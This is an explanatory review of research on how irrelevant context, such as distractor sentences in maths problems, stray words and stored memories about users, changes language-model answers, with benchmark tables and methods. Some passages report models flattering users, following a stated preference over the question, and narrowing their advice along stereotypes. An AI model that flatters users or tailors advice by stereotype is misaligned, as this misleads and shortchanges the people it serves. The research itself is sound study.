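| Related: "The capital of France is Paris." | 7.1 | 3.9 |
| Irrelevant: "Dolphins are mammals." | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Random: "Telescope." | 0.8 | 2.0 |

A second model family, Pythia, showed the same split. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying from the context and at rejecting claims that conflict with what they have learned, and that a random word contains no claim for them to reject.

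An injected date is more like the dolphins than like Munich, so these results suggest that its effect would grow with model size. But larger models also assign more probability to the right answer. After an irrelevant sentence, the correct answer's logit was 3.3 above the stray word's in the smallest Cerebras model and 6.0 above it in the largest. The largest model was therefore less likely to write the stray word instead of the answer, even though the context had raised that word's logit more.

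Studies disagree about whether larger models show more semantic leakage. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) tested four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that the smallest generally leaked least, though the 3-billion model often leaked more than the largest. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (Köprü, Mashal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an irrelevant cheerful or upsetting sentence changed the tone of what followed. In one example, after "She received an angry phone call", a small Llama model wrote that a painting revealed a dark secret about the woman's husband. This leakage decreased with size within each of the two model families tested.

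A model can leak less because it makes little use of its context, not because it has better judgement. Smilga noticed that the smaller models often gave the same continuation whatever colour the prompt mentioned.

The best evidence on more recent models comes from Holtzman and West's *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026). They gave models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 a word, asked for a story, and then had the same model choose which of two stories went with the word, so guessing would be right half the time. When the instructions said only "Your word is", four of the five main models chose correctly at least 97% of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so 78% of the time. Telling Opus not to mention the word or hint at it made no difference, although the word itself never appeared in the stories. Given "lighthouse", it wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. Under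 the same instruction, stories by Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did not reveal the word, while the word could be identified from a 70-billion-parameter model's stories 84% of the time.

These figures probably overstate the effect of an ordinary date or profile, since telling a model that a word is "your word" encourages it to use the word, and telling it to keep the word secret also draws attention to it. The effect also depended on the task. Short jokes revealed nothing about the word, and for 11 of the 15 words Opus told the same joke about atoms. Writing a story involves many choices of setting, character and plot that the word can influence, far more than telling a stock joke or multiplying two numbers.

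## Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems

Word problems are easier to disturb than plain multiplication, because the model first has to decide which numbers to use. One irrelevant sentence can then lead to a wrong answer. In the best-known early test, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, took 100 problems from GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems, and added one sentence just before the question. One of the problems goes like this:

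- The Ferris wheel costs 5 tickets, the roller coaster 4 and the bumper cars 4.
- Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on all three.
- *"Jeanne's neighbor rides 8 kilometers to the bus station every day."*
- The question is how many more tickets she needs.

The answer is 8 whether or not the problem mentions the neighbour. The distance is also 8, so a model that copied it would be right by chance. Researchers call a sentence like the one about the neighbour a distractor, meaning an irrelevant item that someone adds to a prompt to measure its effect.

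Shi and colleagues made the sentences from templates and checked by hand that none changed the correct answer. Their full set, GSM-IC (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context), has 58,052 problems, and they tested a sample of 4,000 on code-davinci-002, a model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The prompt included one worked example so that the model would write out its steps. The model solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of those with an irrelevant sentence added.

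Only six of the 100 problems survived every distractor tried on them. That sounds worse than it is, since each problem had about 40 versions and one slip was enough to fail. The drop from 95% also needs some discounting. Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had already solved, which flatters the score on the originals, so almost any change of wording might have lowered it a little. Comparing different kinds of distractor avoids this weakness:

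| Property of the added sentence | Accuracy if it has the property | Accuracy if not |
|---|---|---|
| Is on the problem's topic | 63.1% | 80.7% |
| Mentions a character from the problem, as in "Jeanne's neighbor" | 68.3% | 76.6% |
| Has a number of similar size to one in the problem or its solution | 70.2% | 74.6% |

The topic of the irrelevant sentence mattered most. The model did much better when the sentence was off-topic, typically giving somebody's shoe size, than when it was related to the problem, such as a sentence about travel in a problem about rides.

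Shi and colleagues then added the instruction "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" to the prompt, which raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. Companies now put similar instructions into system prompts. Putting a distractor into the worked example, with a solution that ignored it, raised accuracy to 76.8%, and combining the two gave 78.1%. Accuracy reached 88.1% when the model answered each problem 20 times and the most common answer counted, though this took more computation. The same voting gave 96% on the original problems.

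### Counting the distractors

GSM-IC has one distractor per problem. To vary the number, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated problems from graphs and called the result GSM-DC. Their program works in four steps:

1. It draws a graph in which each node is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another, with no loops.
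2. It picks out a chain of quantities that leads to the answer. The length of the chain sets the number of reasoning steps.
3. It adds distractor nodes. These may depend on quantities in the chain, but nothing in the chain depends on them, so they can't change the answer.
4. It turns the nodes into sentences and shuffles the distractors in among the rest.

One problem asks how many meat markets the Arts Campus has. The campus has 3 T&T supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion market than the campus has T&T supermarkets, and there are four times as many meat markets as Zion markets. The arithmetic is modulo 5 to keep the numbers small, so 4 Zion markets give 16 meat markets, which reduces to 1. One irrelevant sentence gives the number of supermarkets on a different campus. Another defines the number of seafood supermarkets as the sum of three other quantities, including the number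 of meat markets, and a model could waste several steps calculating it.

Because the program knows the right chain, it can check every step of a solution. At five reasoning steps, Grok-3-Beta got every step right in 43% of problems with one distractor and 19% with 15. GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. This scoring is strict, since one bad step fails the whole solution, and the final answers held up better. (With arithmetic modulo 5, there are also only five possible answers, which makes lucky guesses common.)

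Yang and colleagues report that the error rate $E$ roughly follows a power law in the number of distractors $m$:

$$E(m)\propto m^{\delta}$$

For Grok-3-Beta, the estimated exponent $\delta$ is 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step ones, so adding distractors raises the error rate more in longer problems. The second exponent is hard to reconcile with the scores above. It implies that the error rate grows 3.8 times between one distractor and 15, but Grok's rose from 57% to 81%, or 1.4 times. A 3.8-fold increase from 57% would exceed 100%, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than the formula.

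A distractor can lead a model to calculate the wrong quantities or to make arithmetic errors on the right ones. To separate these effects, Yang and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 30,000 problems without distractors, then tested it on problems that had them. It chose the right solution path in 41.3% of cases, and in 35.9% of cases it also got all the arithmetic right, so wrong paths account for more than nine-tenths of the failures. Among solutions on the right path, 13% contained an arithmetic error, compared with 2% for a model whose training problems included distractors. Yang and colleagues conclude that irrelevant sentences also interfere with arithmetic, but this evidence is indirect because it compares two differently trained models.

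Training on distractors helped a great deal, provided there were enough of them. These are the percentages of problems with every step right, on problems of up to 15 steps:

| Distractors in the training problems | Test problems with distractors | Test problems without |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 82.0% |
| Few | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| Mixed numbers | 73.2% | 78.1% |
| Many | 78.0% | 82.3% |

Training with many distractors did not lower the model's accuracy on ordinary problems. But the same program generated the training and test problems, so the model may have learned to recognise that program's distractors. No larger model was trained this way. On problems of 16 to 22 steps, longer than any in training, the best version scored only 18.6% when distractors were present.

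### Models that reason before answering

GSM-IC is now essentially solved. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on its hardest kinds of distractor, and all three kept high accuracy. These are reasoning models, trained to write out long working before they answer. The GSM-DC test used older models, so their low scores are a poor guide to what today's models can do.

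Gema and colleagues therefore wrote a test that added nontrivial distractors to a trivial question. In a typical prompt, you have an apple and an orange, up to five mathematical statements follow, for instance about probabilities, and the final question is how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. With little or no reasoning, the models were nearly always right. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% with mathematical distractors, and to about 80% with pieces of Python code. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was mostly stable with the mathematical distractors.

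The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways, and each has a weakness. In one, they required the model to use a set number of tokens. A model that must write thousands of tokens about two pieces of fruit has little to discuss besides the distractors. In the other, they let the model choose the length, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. But a model may write more because it is already confused, so the extra length may not have caused the errors. A third version, which set a token budget but told the model that it need not use all of it, is more convincing. The Claude models still did worse with longer reasoning.

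The type of distractor again mattered. When Gema and colleagues replaced the mathematical distractors with remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment, accuracy never fell by more than about 2 points. An injected date or a line about the user's dog is more like these remarks than like a probability puzzle, so it would probably have little effect on accuracy in a simple calculation.

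*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) still reports losses on harder mathematics, using problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 87.7% of the problems when they appeared alone, 81.3% with a random document in the prompt and 83.3% with a stranger's chat history. The contest has only 30 problems, so a drop of 6 points is about two problems. DeepSeek R1 lost a similar amount to random text but fell from 76% to 41.4% when a language model had written the added text to resemble the problem. By contrast, gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's larger downloadable model, lost 3 points to such text and more than 6 to a random document.

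*DAGGER* (2026) found that reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points when Bangla word problems included distractors, while some ordinary models lost up to 41. The reasoning models also wrote about five times as many tokens. Distractors about people or things related to the main character caused the most errors, much as in GSM-IC.

In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put a long extract from Shakespeare's plays in front of 400 mathematical olympiad problems. No model should mistake the extract for part of the problem.

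| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Change in reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | −43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | −32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | −51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | −14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | −21% |

Gemini solved only ten fewer problems, which could be chance, but all five models did worse. The researchers read through the reasoning of a sixth model, Qwen3-32B, on easier problems and found no sign of confusion. The reasoning included a brief note that the Shakespeare was irrelevant, then continued with the mathematics. The reduction was mostly in checking. The working up to the first possible answer shrank by 12%, and everything after that by 36%.

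To test whether the extract itself caused this, Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from almost finished reasoning and had the model generate them again with different amounts of Shakespeare at the start of the prompt. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time with no extract, 26% with 128 tokens of it and 46% with 16,000. The earlier reasoning was the same each time, so the extract must have caused the difference. This is a fairly pure case of silent influence, because the user can't tell from the final answer that the model checked its work less.

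Asking for maximum effort recovered 3 or 4 points for two of the models but lowered gpt-oss-120b's score further. Shorter reasoning can't fully explain the drop. After Rodionov and colleagues trained a smaller model on prompts with irrelevant text, it reasoned for almost as long with Shakespeare in the prompt as without, but its accuracy was still 2.3 points lower with it.

In the fruit test, more reasoning made models worse, while in the Shakespeare test they did worse and reasoned less. These results are compatible because the tasks differ. Counting two fruits needs no working, so extra reasoning only gives a model more chances to be misled by the distractors. An olympiad problem needs a lot of working, and a first answer is often wrong, so a model that skips its checks will miss errors. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may well lose less accuracy.

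### Relevance or length

Every distractor also makes the prompt longer, so some of the harm might come from length alone. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested this by putting blank space between the facts of a problem and its question. On GSM8K, 7,500 tokens of blank space lowered GPT-4o's score by 7 points and an older Claude model's by about 4, but raised Gemini 2.0's by nearly 8. They also masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the problem and the question, whose position numbers were still separated by a gap. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters lost 1.7 points with 3,750 hidden tokens and 19.6 with 30,000.

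Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that neither masked text nor blank space is a fair test of length. Liu had small models look up a number, such as the secret code of "the river", in a text of up to 32,000 tokens. When the rest of the text was neutral, such as random words or one repeated sentence, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters was right at least 96% of the time. When a mask hid the same filler, accuracy at the greatest length fell to about half, probably because training never includes such large gaps between positions. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, adding 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered the same model's score by 23 points, while the same amount of neutral text lowered it by less than 2.

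In the look-up task, accuracy dropped to between 11% and 21% when Liu replaced the neutral text with more statements about secret codes. Most of the loss came from statements that gave the river a second code, which contradicted the first and left the question without a clear answer. Because those statements were relevant to the question, the drop is weaker evidence than it appears that content matters more than length. In shorter texts, where the extra statements gave codes only for other things, accuracy stayed at 97% or higher.

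Length may therefore explain part of the drop in accuracy after a long extract from Shakespeare, but it can't explain the drop on GSM-IC. Each GSM-IC distractor was a single short sentence, and on-topic sentences lowered accuracy by nearly 18 points more than off-topic ones.

### A number that seems to be there for a reason

Textbook and exam problems rarely contain numbers that the pupil doesn't need, so a pupil may reasonably assume that every number matters, as Grice's maxim of relation would suggest. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information also made children, and some adults, worse at solving problems. Perhaps a model that uses an irrelevant number is following the convention that problems include only what is needed, and shouldn't count as distracted.

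This objection applies well to an example from *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." He has 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and a Llama 3 model both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The word "but" suggests that the small kiwis should be treated differently, and a pupil might wonder whether to leave them out. *GSM-Symbolic* suggests that models tend to turn every statement into an operation because they learned from problems containing only necessary information. Gema and colleagues also noticed reasoning models trying to use everything in the prompt, and remark that this may often be desirable.

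The objection also fits some of the GSM-IC results. Sentences that seemed to belong to the problem did the most harm, and telling the model it could ignore irrelevant information helped. But that instruction recovered only 5.4 of the 22.6 points lost. If the model had simply misjudged what the problem's author wanted, the instruction should have helped more.

Taking the most common of 20 answers cut the loss from 22.6 points to 7.9, so most of the errors were apparently lapses that the model didn't repeat consistently. If the model had consistently treated the irrelevant number as part of the problem, it would have tended to give the same wrong answer each time, and that answer would have won the vote.

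Some errors don't involve the irrelevant number. In another GSM-IC problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, and the question is how much she will spend on soap in a year. The answer is $48. The distractor says that a neighbour buys shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. With one style of prompt, the model used the 10 and answered $960. With another, it answered $96, which is 12 times $8. That calculation left out the fact that a bar lasts two months and did not use the 10. Treating every number as relevant would not lead to $96. Nor would contextual entrainment, the tendency to favour words already in the prompt, since 96 wasn't in the prompt.

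Worked examples should correct a mistaken expectation, but the Llama 3 model in *GSM-Symbolic* scored the same when given eight examples of problems with an irrelevant statement, each with a solution that ignored it. The models that read Shakespeare before an olympiad problem probably did not think the extract was part of the problem either, since the one whose reasoning the researchers examined called the extract irrelevant.

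Reasonable expectation therefore explains the kiwi example better than the soap or Shakespeare examples. It is an even weaker excuse for mistakes caused by injected context, because the model can tell from the markers around a system prompt that the date in it isn't part of the user's problem.

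## Stored facts about the user in unrelated answers

In May 2025, Simon Willison gave ChatGPT a photo of his dog and asked it to dress the dog in a pelican costume. ChatGPT also added a background sign for Half Moon Bay, a California town he had mentioned in earlier chats but not in that one. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, complained more generally that a single question from two months earlier can keep coming up as if it were a deep interest, "with undue mentions in perpetuity".

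Over-personalization is the use of stored facts about a user where the question doesn't call for them. In a question about the price of fairground rides, a neighbour's bus journey never matters, so a model can safely learn to ignore it. A stored fact is harder to handle because it concerns the user and may well matter to a later question, which is why the product keeps it.

### How a memory system works

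A language model retains nothing from one chat to the next. A memory system is software that saves information from earlier chats and puts some of it into the context of later ones. It usually works in four steps:

1. A model reads a chat and extracts facts about the user.
2. The software stores them as a list of notes, a running summary or a searchable collection.
3. When a new question arrives, the software retrieves the facts that look related to it. Some products skip this step and use everything.
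4. The software inserts the facts into the context, in the system prompt or next to the question.

In the first version of ChatGPT's memory, from February 2024, the model extracted facts about the user during the chat. Willison got it to output its instructions, which described a tool called "bio". Anything the model wrote to this tool appeared in the context of future conversations, and users could read and delete the notes. Mikhail Parakhin, whom Willison quotes, recalled that Microsoft's Bing team, by contrast, hid its user profiles after people objected to entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies".

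Other systems extract facts after the chat. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) built one for an experiment at Google DeepMind and give its full prompt in *Tailored to you*. In it, they tell a model to record what it has learned about the user in as much detail as possible, for instance "has fond childhood memories of eating fondue" instead of "likes fondue". At the end of each day, the model merged the new information with the summary from earlier days, and the result went into the next day's system prompt.

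Extracting a fact from a conversation can distort it. If someone asks about sourdough once, on behalf of a friend, a note such as "interested in baking" leaves out the friend and the date. A similar omission may explain why the model treated Karpathy's single question as a deep interest.

Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also added details of past conversations to the start of every new one, which is always-on injection. (Claude's first memory feature, a few months later, let the model search old chats instead.) A system that selects facts typically does so by comparing meanings. A separate model turns the question and each stored fact into vectors, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The software then computes the cosine similarity of the question's vector $q$ and each fact's vector $m$:

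$$\cos(q,m)=\frac{q\cdot m}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and near 0 if the texts have little in common. The software inserts the facts with the highest results, often the top three or five.

This rule always returns facts, even when none are relevant. If all of a user's stored facts are about cooking and the question is about web security, the software still inserts the five cooking facts most similar to the question. Requiring a minimum similarity would keep these out, but a similar fact can also be unhelpful. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, give the example of a user who asks for audio to fall asleep to. The stored fact that this user likes music with a strong rhythm is close in meaning to the request, but it may lead the model to recommend fast tracks.

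### OP-Bench

The most direct test of over-personalization comes from Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*. They took long conversations from an existing dataset, LoCoMo, extracted a profile for each of 20 users and had a language model write questions that these users might ask. After human review, 1,700 questions remained, covering three types of failure:

| Failure | Questions | Example |
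|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance | 418 | A user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP and HTTPS differ |
| Repetition | 882 | A user who talks about working from home asks several different questions about productivity |
| Sycophancy | 400 | A user who never mentioned studying abroad asks, "Do you remember when I told you I studied abroad in Germany?" |

Only the irrelevance questions test whether a model brings up facts that the question doesn't call for. Of these, 318 are clearly unrelated to the user's interests. The other 100 are "baiting" questions, which seem related to the user's profile but aren't. In one, a software engineer asks what to do with a visiting six-year-old nephew.

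Hu and colleagues tested six models in five set-ups. One had no memory, and one used simple retrieval of the kind described above. The other three used the memory systems Mem0, MemU and MemOS, which do more processing, such as condensing chats into facts or building up a picture of the user. Each system could supply up to five items per question. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, graded the answers for irrelevance and sycophancy. For repetition, the researchers measured how similar a model's answers to different questions were. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini as the model under test:

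| Set-up | Fully irrelevant questions | Baiting questions | Repetition | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.94 | 99.60 | 71.92 | 83.10 |
| Simple retrieval | 77.61 | 59.00 | 63.29 | 55.96 |
| Mem0 | 48.15 | 46.20 | 55.98 | 46.32 |
| MemOS | 42.74 | 36.60 | 54.73 | 41.86 |
| MemU | 37.97 | 37.40 | 53.96 | 40.46 |

Across all six models, adding memory lowered the overall score by between 26.2% and 61.1%.

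Hu and colleagues then looked for the cause and found that the memory systems still retrieved many items on fully irrelevant questions, most of them with low similarity to the question. On baiting questions, the similarity was high, averaging about 80% for MemU, so a stricter cutoff would not have helped. They also found that a memory token got, on average, more than twice as much attention as a question token.

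### What the scores can support

A model without memory can't bring up the user's cooking, because nothing in its context mentions it. Its score of 99.94 on irrelevant questions is almost guaranteed, so a percentage drop from that level makes memory look worse than a fair comparison would. The scores with memory are still informative on their own, because a model that always recognised irrelevant facts would score close to 100, while GPT-4o-mini with MemU scored 38.

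The overall scores are less dependable than the separate ones. They combine irrelevance with sycophancy and repetition, and no single way of averaging the separate scores reproduces every overall score. For example, weighting every question equally gives a drop of about 44% for GPT-4o-mini with MemU, but the reported drop is 51%.

The candidate questions for OP-Bench were written to provoke over-personalization. For each one, reviewers compared an answer written with memory to one written without, and kept the question only if the memory answer was the inappropriate one. They kept only 1,700 of the 4,289 candidates. Because the remaining questions were already known to cause trouble for a model with memory, the benchmark's scores don't measure how often ordinary questions do.

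This objection carries less weight against the comparison between memory systems, since all of them faced the same questions. One might suppose that the elaborate systems intrude more because they remember more. On LoCoMo's own questions about past conversations, MemOS did get 78% right and simple retrieval only 49%. But Mem0 got 6% right and still intruded much more than simple retrieval. (A score that low also raises doubts about whether Mem0 was working properly.)

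The attention measurements don't establish a cause, since a model might attend strongly to a stored fact while determining that it is irrelevant. Unlike Niu and colleagues, Hu and colleagues didn't switch off any attention heads to test the effect, so their ratio is consistent with what they call "memory hijacking" but doesn't prove it.

### Filtering the memories

Hu and colleagues also tried five ways of cleaning up the retrieved memories before or during the answer. Three had a model judge the memories' relevance, using a short reminder, worked examples, or a critique and rewrite of its first answer. The other two condensed the memories into notes related to the question.

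With GPT-4o-mini, the reminder, the worked examples and one of the condensing methods raised OP-Bench scores by up to 20%, but lowered scores on LoCoMo's memory questions by up to 8.5%. The critique and the other condensing method left LoCoMo scores roughly unchanged and improved OP-Bench scores by at most 6.7%. Every combination stayed well below the OP-Bench score without memory, partly because no useful memory system could match a model that knows nothing about the user.

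The trade-off itself is more telling. A filter strict enough to remove most of the irrelevant facts also removed some that the model needed.

### A police officer asks about GDP

OP-Bench tested models such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now well behind the leading ones. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also separates two kinds of stored information. One is a profile with ten entries, including age, job, income, physical and mental health, and a stated preference. The other is a set of past chats, from which the software retrieves up to three passages.

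The paper describes three of the four patterns of irrelevant personalization it mentions. In the mildest, the model adds an unnecessary reference to the user's personal details. When a retired police officer asked what GDP measures, Claude Haiku 4.5 defined it correctly and then compared it to the way "crime statistics measure a city's safety".

A model can also turn an explanation into personal advice. When asked what liquidity means in finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro first offered condolences for a grandparent's death, which it had inferred from a note about an inheritance. It then explained why liquidity mattered for that money.

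In the last case, the model answers the question and then offers unrequested support. For example, one student asked for a plain explanation of a balance sheet. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave one, then mentioned her new baby, lack of sleep and money worries, and suggested counselling.

GPT-5.1 graded how well each model avoided such unneeded mentions on questions of this kind, from 0 (answers full of irrelevant personal detail) to 100 (none). When given no personal information, every model scored 99 or more.

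| Model | Profile only | Retrieved chats only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 97.3 | 100 | 96.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3 | 100 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.0 | 91.4 | 61.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.5 | 99.3 | 33.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 99.6 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.7 | 98.6 | 21.5 |

The profile caused nearly all the irrelevant mentions. Part of the reason may be that the software inserted past chats only if a classifier labeled the question as needing them, so it may often have inserted none when the user asked for a definition of GDP. In OP-Bench, where retrieval ran on every question, retrieved memories did cause irrelevant mentions.

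The profile, by contrast, was always attached to the user's own message. A model could reasonably assume, in line with Grice's maxim of relation, that the user had mentioned it for a reason. A profile in a system prompt might have less effect.

The ranking of models is unreliable. In a follow-up that varied the number of retrieved passages, Wang and colleagues again reported scores for the setting with a profile and three passages. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 51 instead of 15.6, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 20 instead of 79.1, which reversed their order. Both sets of figures still show that a profile leads to irrelevant mentions.

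### What the profile leaves out

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a user's profile influences answers that don't mention it. They asked open questions, such as what the common kinds of side income are, on behalf of 50 invented people, and pooled the suggestions from all the answers. A language model then marked which suggestions would be useful to each person. On average, answers given without the person's profile contained 81% of the suggestions useful to that person, compared with 44% for answers given with it.

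The omissions followed stereotypes. People aged 22 or under got suggestions for online surveys and small digital tasks, women got suggestions for selling crafts, and people in poor health seldom got suggestions for consulting. With 42 suggestions compared for each trait, one or two differences could be significant at the usual 5% level by chance, so the individual examples are less certain than the overall narrowing. Raters gave the narrowed answers 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness and the full ones 4.6.

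Another experiment gives stronger evidence that the stored fact causes the change. The profiles stated a philosophical preference, such as pragmatism over German idealism, and the question asked the model to assess a philosopher like Hegel. When the researchers reversed the preference and left the rest of the profile unchanged, 94.8% of the answers switched to the opposite side. OpenAI reported in 2025 that memory sometimes made ChatGPT's flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

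Prompting the model to first assess whether it needed the personal information removed most of the unneeded mentions. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 15.6 to 91.0. But its answers to open questions contained only 39% of the useful suggestions, compared with 31% without the prompt and 83% when it had no personal information. A model can evidently stop mentioning a user's circumstances but still tailor its suggestions to them.

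### Ignore, support or dominate

In the studies so far, the right thing to do with a stored fact is almost always to leave it out. A model could do well simply by never using its memory. Feng and colleagues avoid this by including questions where a stored preference should count. Their benchmark, RPEval, sorts pairs of a preference and a question into three classes:

- Ignore: the preference has no bearing on the question.
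- Support: the answer should include suggestions based on the preference alongside general ones.
- Dominate: the preference should determine the whole answer.

GPT-4.1 generated the pairs, and people checked a test set of 953. The researchers asked models to choose the right class and told them explicitly to judge whether the preference applied. These are the percentages correct:

| | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
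|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86 | 100 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38 | 78 | 82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 | 34 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 58 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 84 | 24 |

Guessing at random would get a third of the "ignore" cases right. GPT-5 got only 12% right, which must reflect a bias towards finding a use for the preference and not just confusion. When the prompt contained three to eight irrelevant preferences, people rejected all of them in 75% of cases, but GPT-5 never did.

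Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. The table supports this only in part, since Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model, did worst on "ignore". People also disagreed with the official answer in 14% of the "ignore" cases, which suggests that some of them are matters of taste. These results come from models choosing labels, which is not the same as writing answers, but the researchers saw the same bias when models wrote full answers. The models often used irrelevant preferences and hardly ever overlooked relevant ones.

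They trace this to contextual entrainment. In one example, a user wanted a gift for a cat, and the stored preferences included the words "reunion" and "lively". Both words became more likely in the answer, and the answer drifted towards party ideas.

Their proposed remedy is to reason backwards from the wording of the question. Let $q$ be the question, $m$ the stored preferences and $i$ a possible intention, such as wanting rhythmic music or wanting any music that helps with sleep. Bayes' rule gives

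$$P(i\mid q,m)\propto P(q\mid i,m)\,P(i\mid m)$$

The last two factors are how likely someone with the intention would be to phrase the question this way, and how plausible the intention is for this user. Someone who wanted drums at bedtime would probably have said so, so the omission counts against that reading. A language model can't supply these probabilities directly. Instead, it generates the question a user with each intention would have typed and ranks the intentions by how close that question is to the real one. It also ranks them by plausibility, and the intention with the best combined rank is chosen.

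On questions with several preferences, this method raised the share of answers that handled all of them correctly from 1.3% to 24%. Feng and colleagues also report that it resolved about 80% of the cases they tried where a large commercial assistant had failed. But by the strictest count, the method handled 73% of these cases correctly and an ordinary prompt handled 48%, so much of the apparent improvement would have happened without the method. A simple reminder to use only relevant preferences lowered the 48% to 13%.

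### Memory in more recent models

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) tests the most recent models of any of these studies. It uses histories for 200 users, built from anonymized social media activity with invented chats and calendars added. The models received either a user's full history, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, or a compact memory of a few thousand. One test asks general questions that need no personal information and scores how well the model avoids using any. Another asks questions where personal information should help.

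| Model and source of information | Holding back on general questions | Using personal information well |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, full history | 85.2 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5.5, written summary | 77.9 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.5, Mem0 | 74.9 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, full history | 75.1 | 45.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, written summary | 78.0 | 52.5 |

These scores can't be compared with OP-Bench's because the judge and questions were different. Within these results, GPT-5.5 was better at leaving out personal information when it had the full history, which on these questions contained about 80 times as much text as the summary, so the amount of personal information isn't the whole problem. A summary turns scattered remarks into statements about the user, which may be easier for a model to bring up, as with the profiles in Wang and colleagues' study. But the summary had the opposite effect on Gemini, so this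 explanation can't hold for every model.

The last column shows why a memory is useful. Both models gave better personal answers with a summary than with the full history, and Gemini did so without losing restraint.

### What users gain

People may also like answers that lose points on a benchmark. Wang and colleagues had raters judge how useful answers were to questions that required no personal information. Plain answers averaged 3.1 out of 5, and answers written with a profile averaged 3.4. The gap is small, and the percentages in the breakdown suggest only about 50 ratings for each type of answer, too few to rule out chance. Answers written with retrieved chats alone averaged highest, at 3.8, but hardly ever mentioned the user, so raters don't seem to have been rewarding the mentions themselves.

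The comparison with crime statistics in the police officer example may help some readers understand GDP, while others may find it unnecessary. GPT-5.1 graded it without feedback from any retired police officers.

Akbulut and colleagues followed real users for longer. In their experiment, published in September 2026, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days talking to a chatbot about their relationships. One group's chatbot had no memory, another's received a summary of the previous days' chats, and a third's received a profile based on a long questionnaire about personality, life events, politics and hobbies.

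People clearly noticed the difference and rated both personalized chatbots as knowing them better than the chatbot with no memory. But they didn't find the personalized chatbots more useful or competent, or feel closer to them. They also didn't find them creepier or their answers less appropriate. All three groups rated their chatbot as more useful as the days went by.

This is limited evidence about unneeded mentions, because every conversation was about the participant's own life and stored facts were usually relevant. The system prompt also told the model to use only clearly relevant details, to avoid dwelling on one of them, and not to announce what information it had. The experiment therefore tested careful personalization on suitable topics, and even there the benefit was hard to detect. It didn't test how people react to stored facts in unrelated answers, such as condolences in a definition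 of liquidity.

How a product personalizes may also matter. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which people preferred answers from models trained on their own preferences to answers from models given the same kind of information in the prompt, and to answers with no personalization.

Memory did appear to affect what people told the chatbot. When it remembered earlier chats, the number of personal details they disclosed grew faster from day to day. However, these people did not report more intimate conversations than other participants did. The more people disclose, the more a memory system can store, and any of those details could later appear in an unrelated answer.

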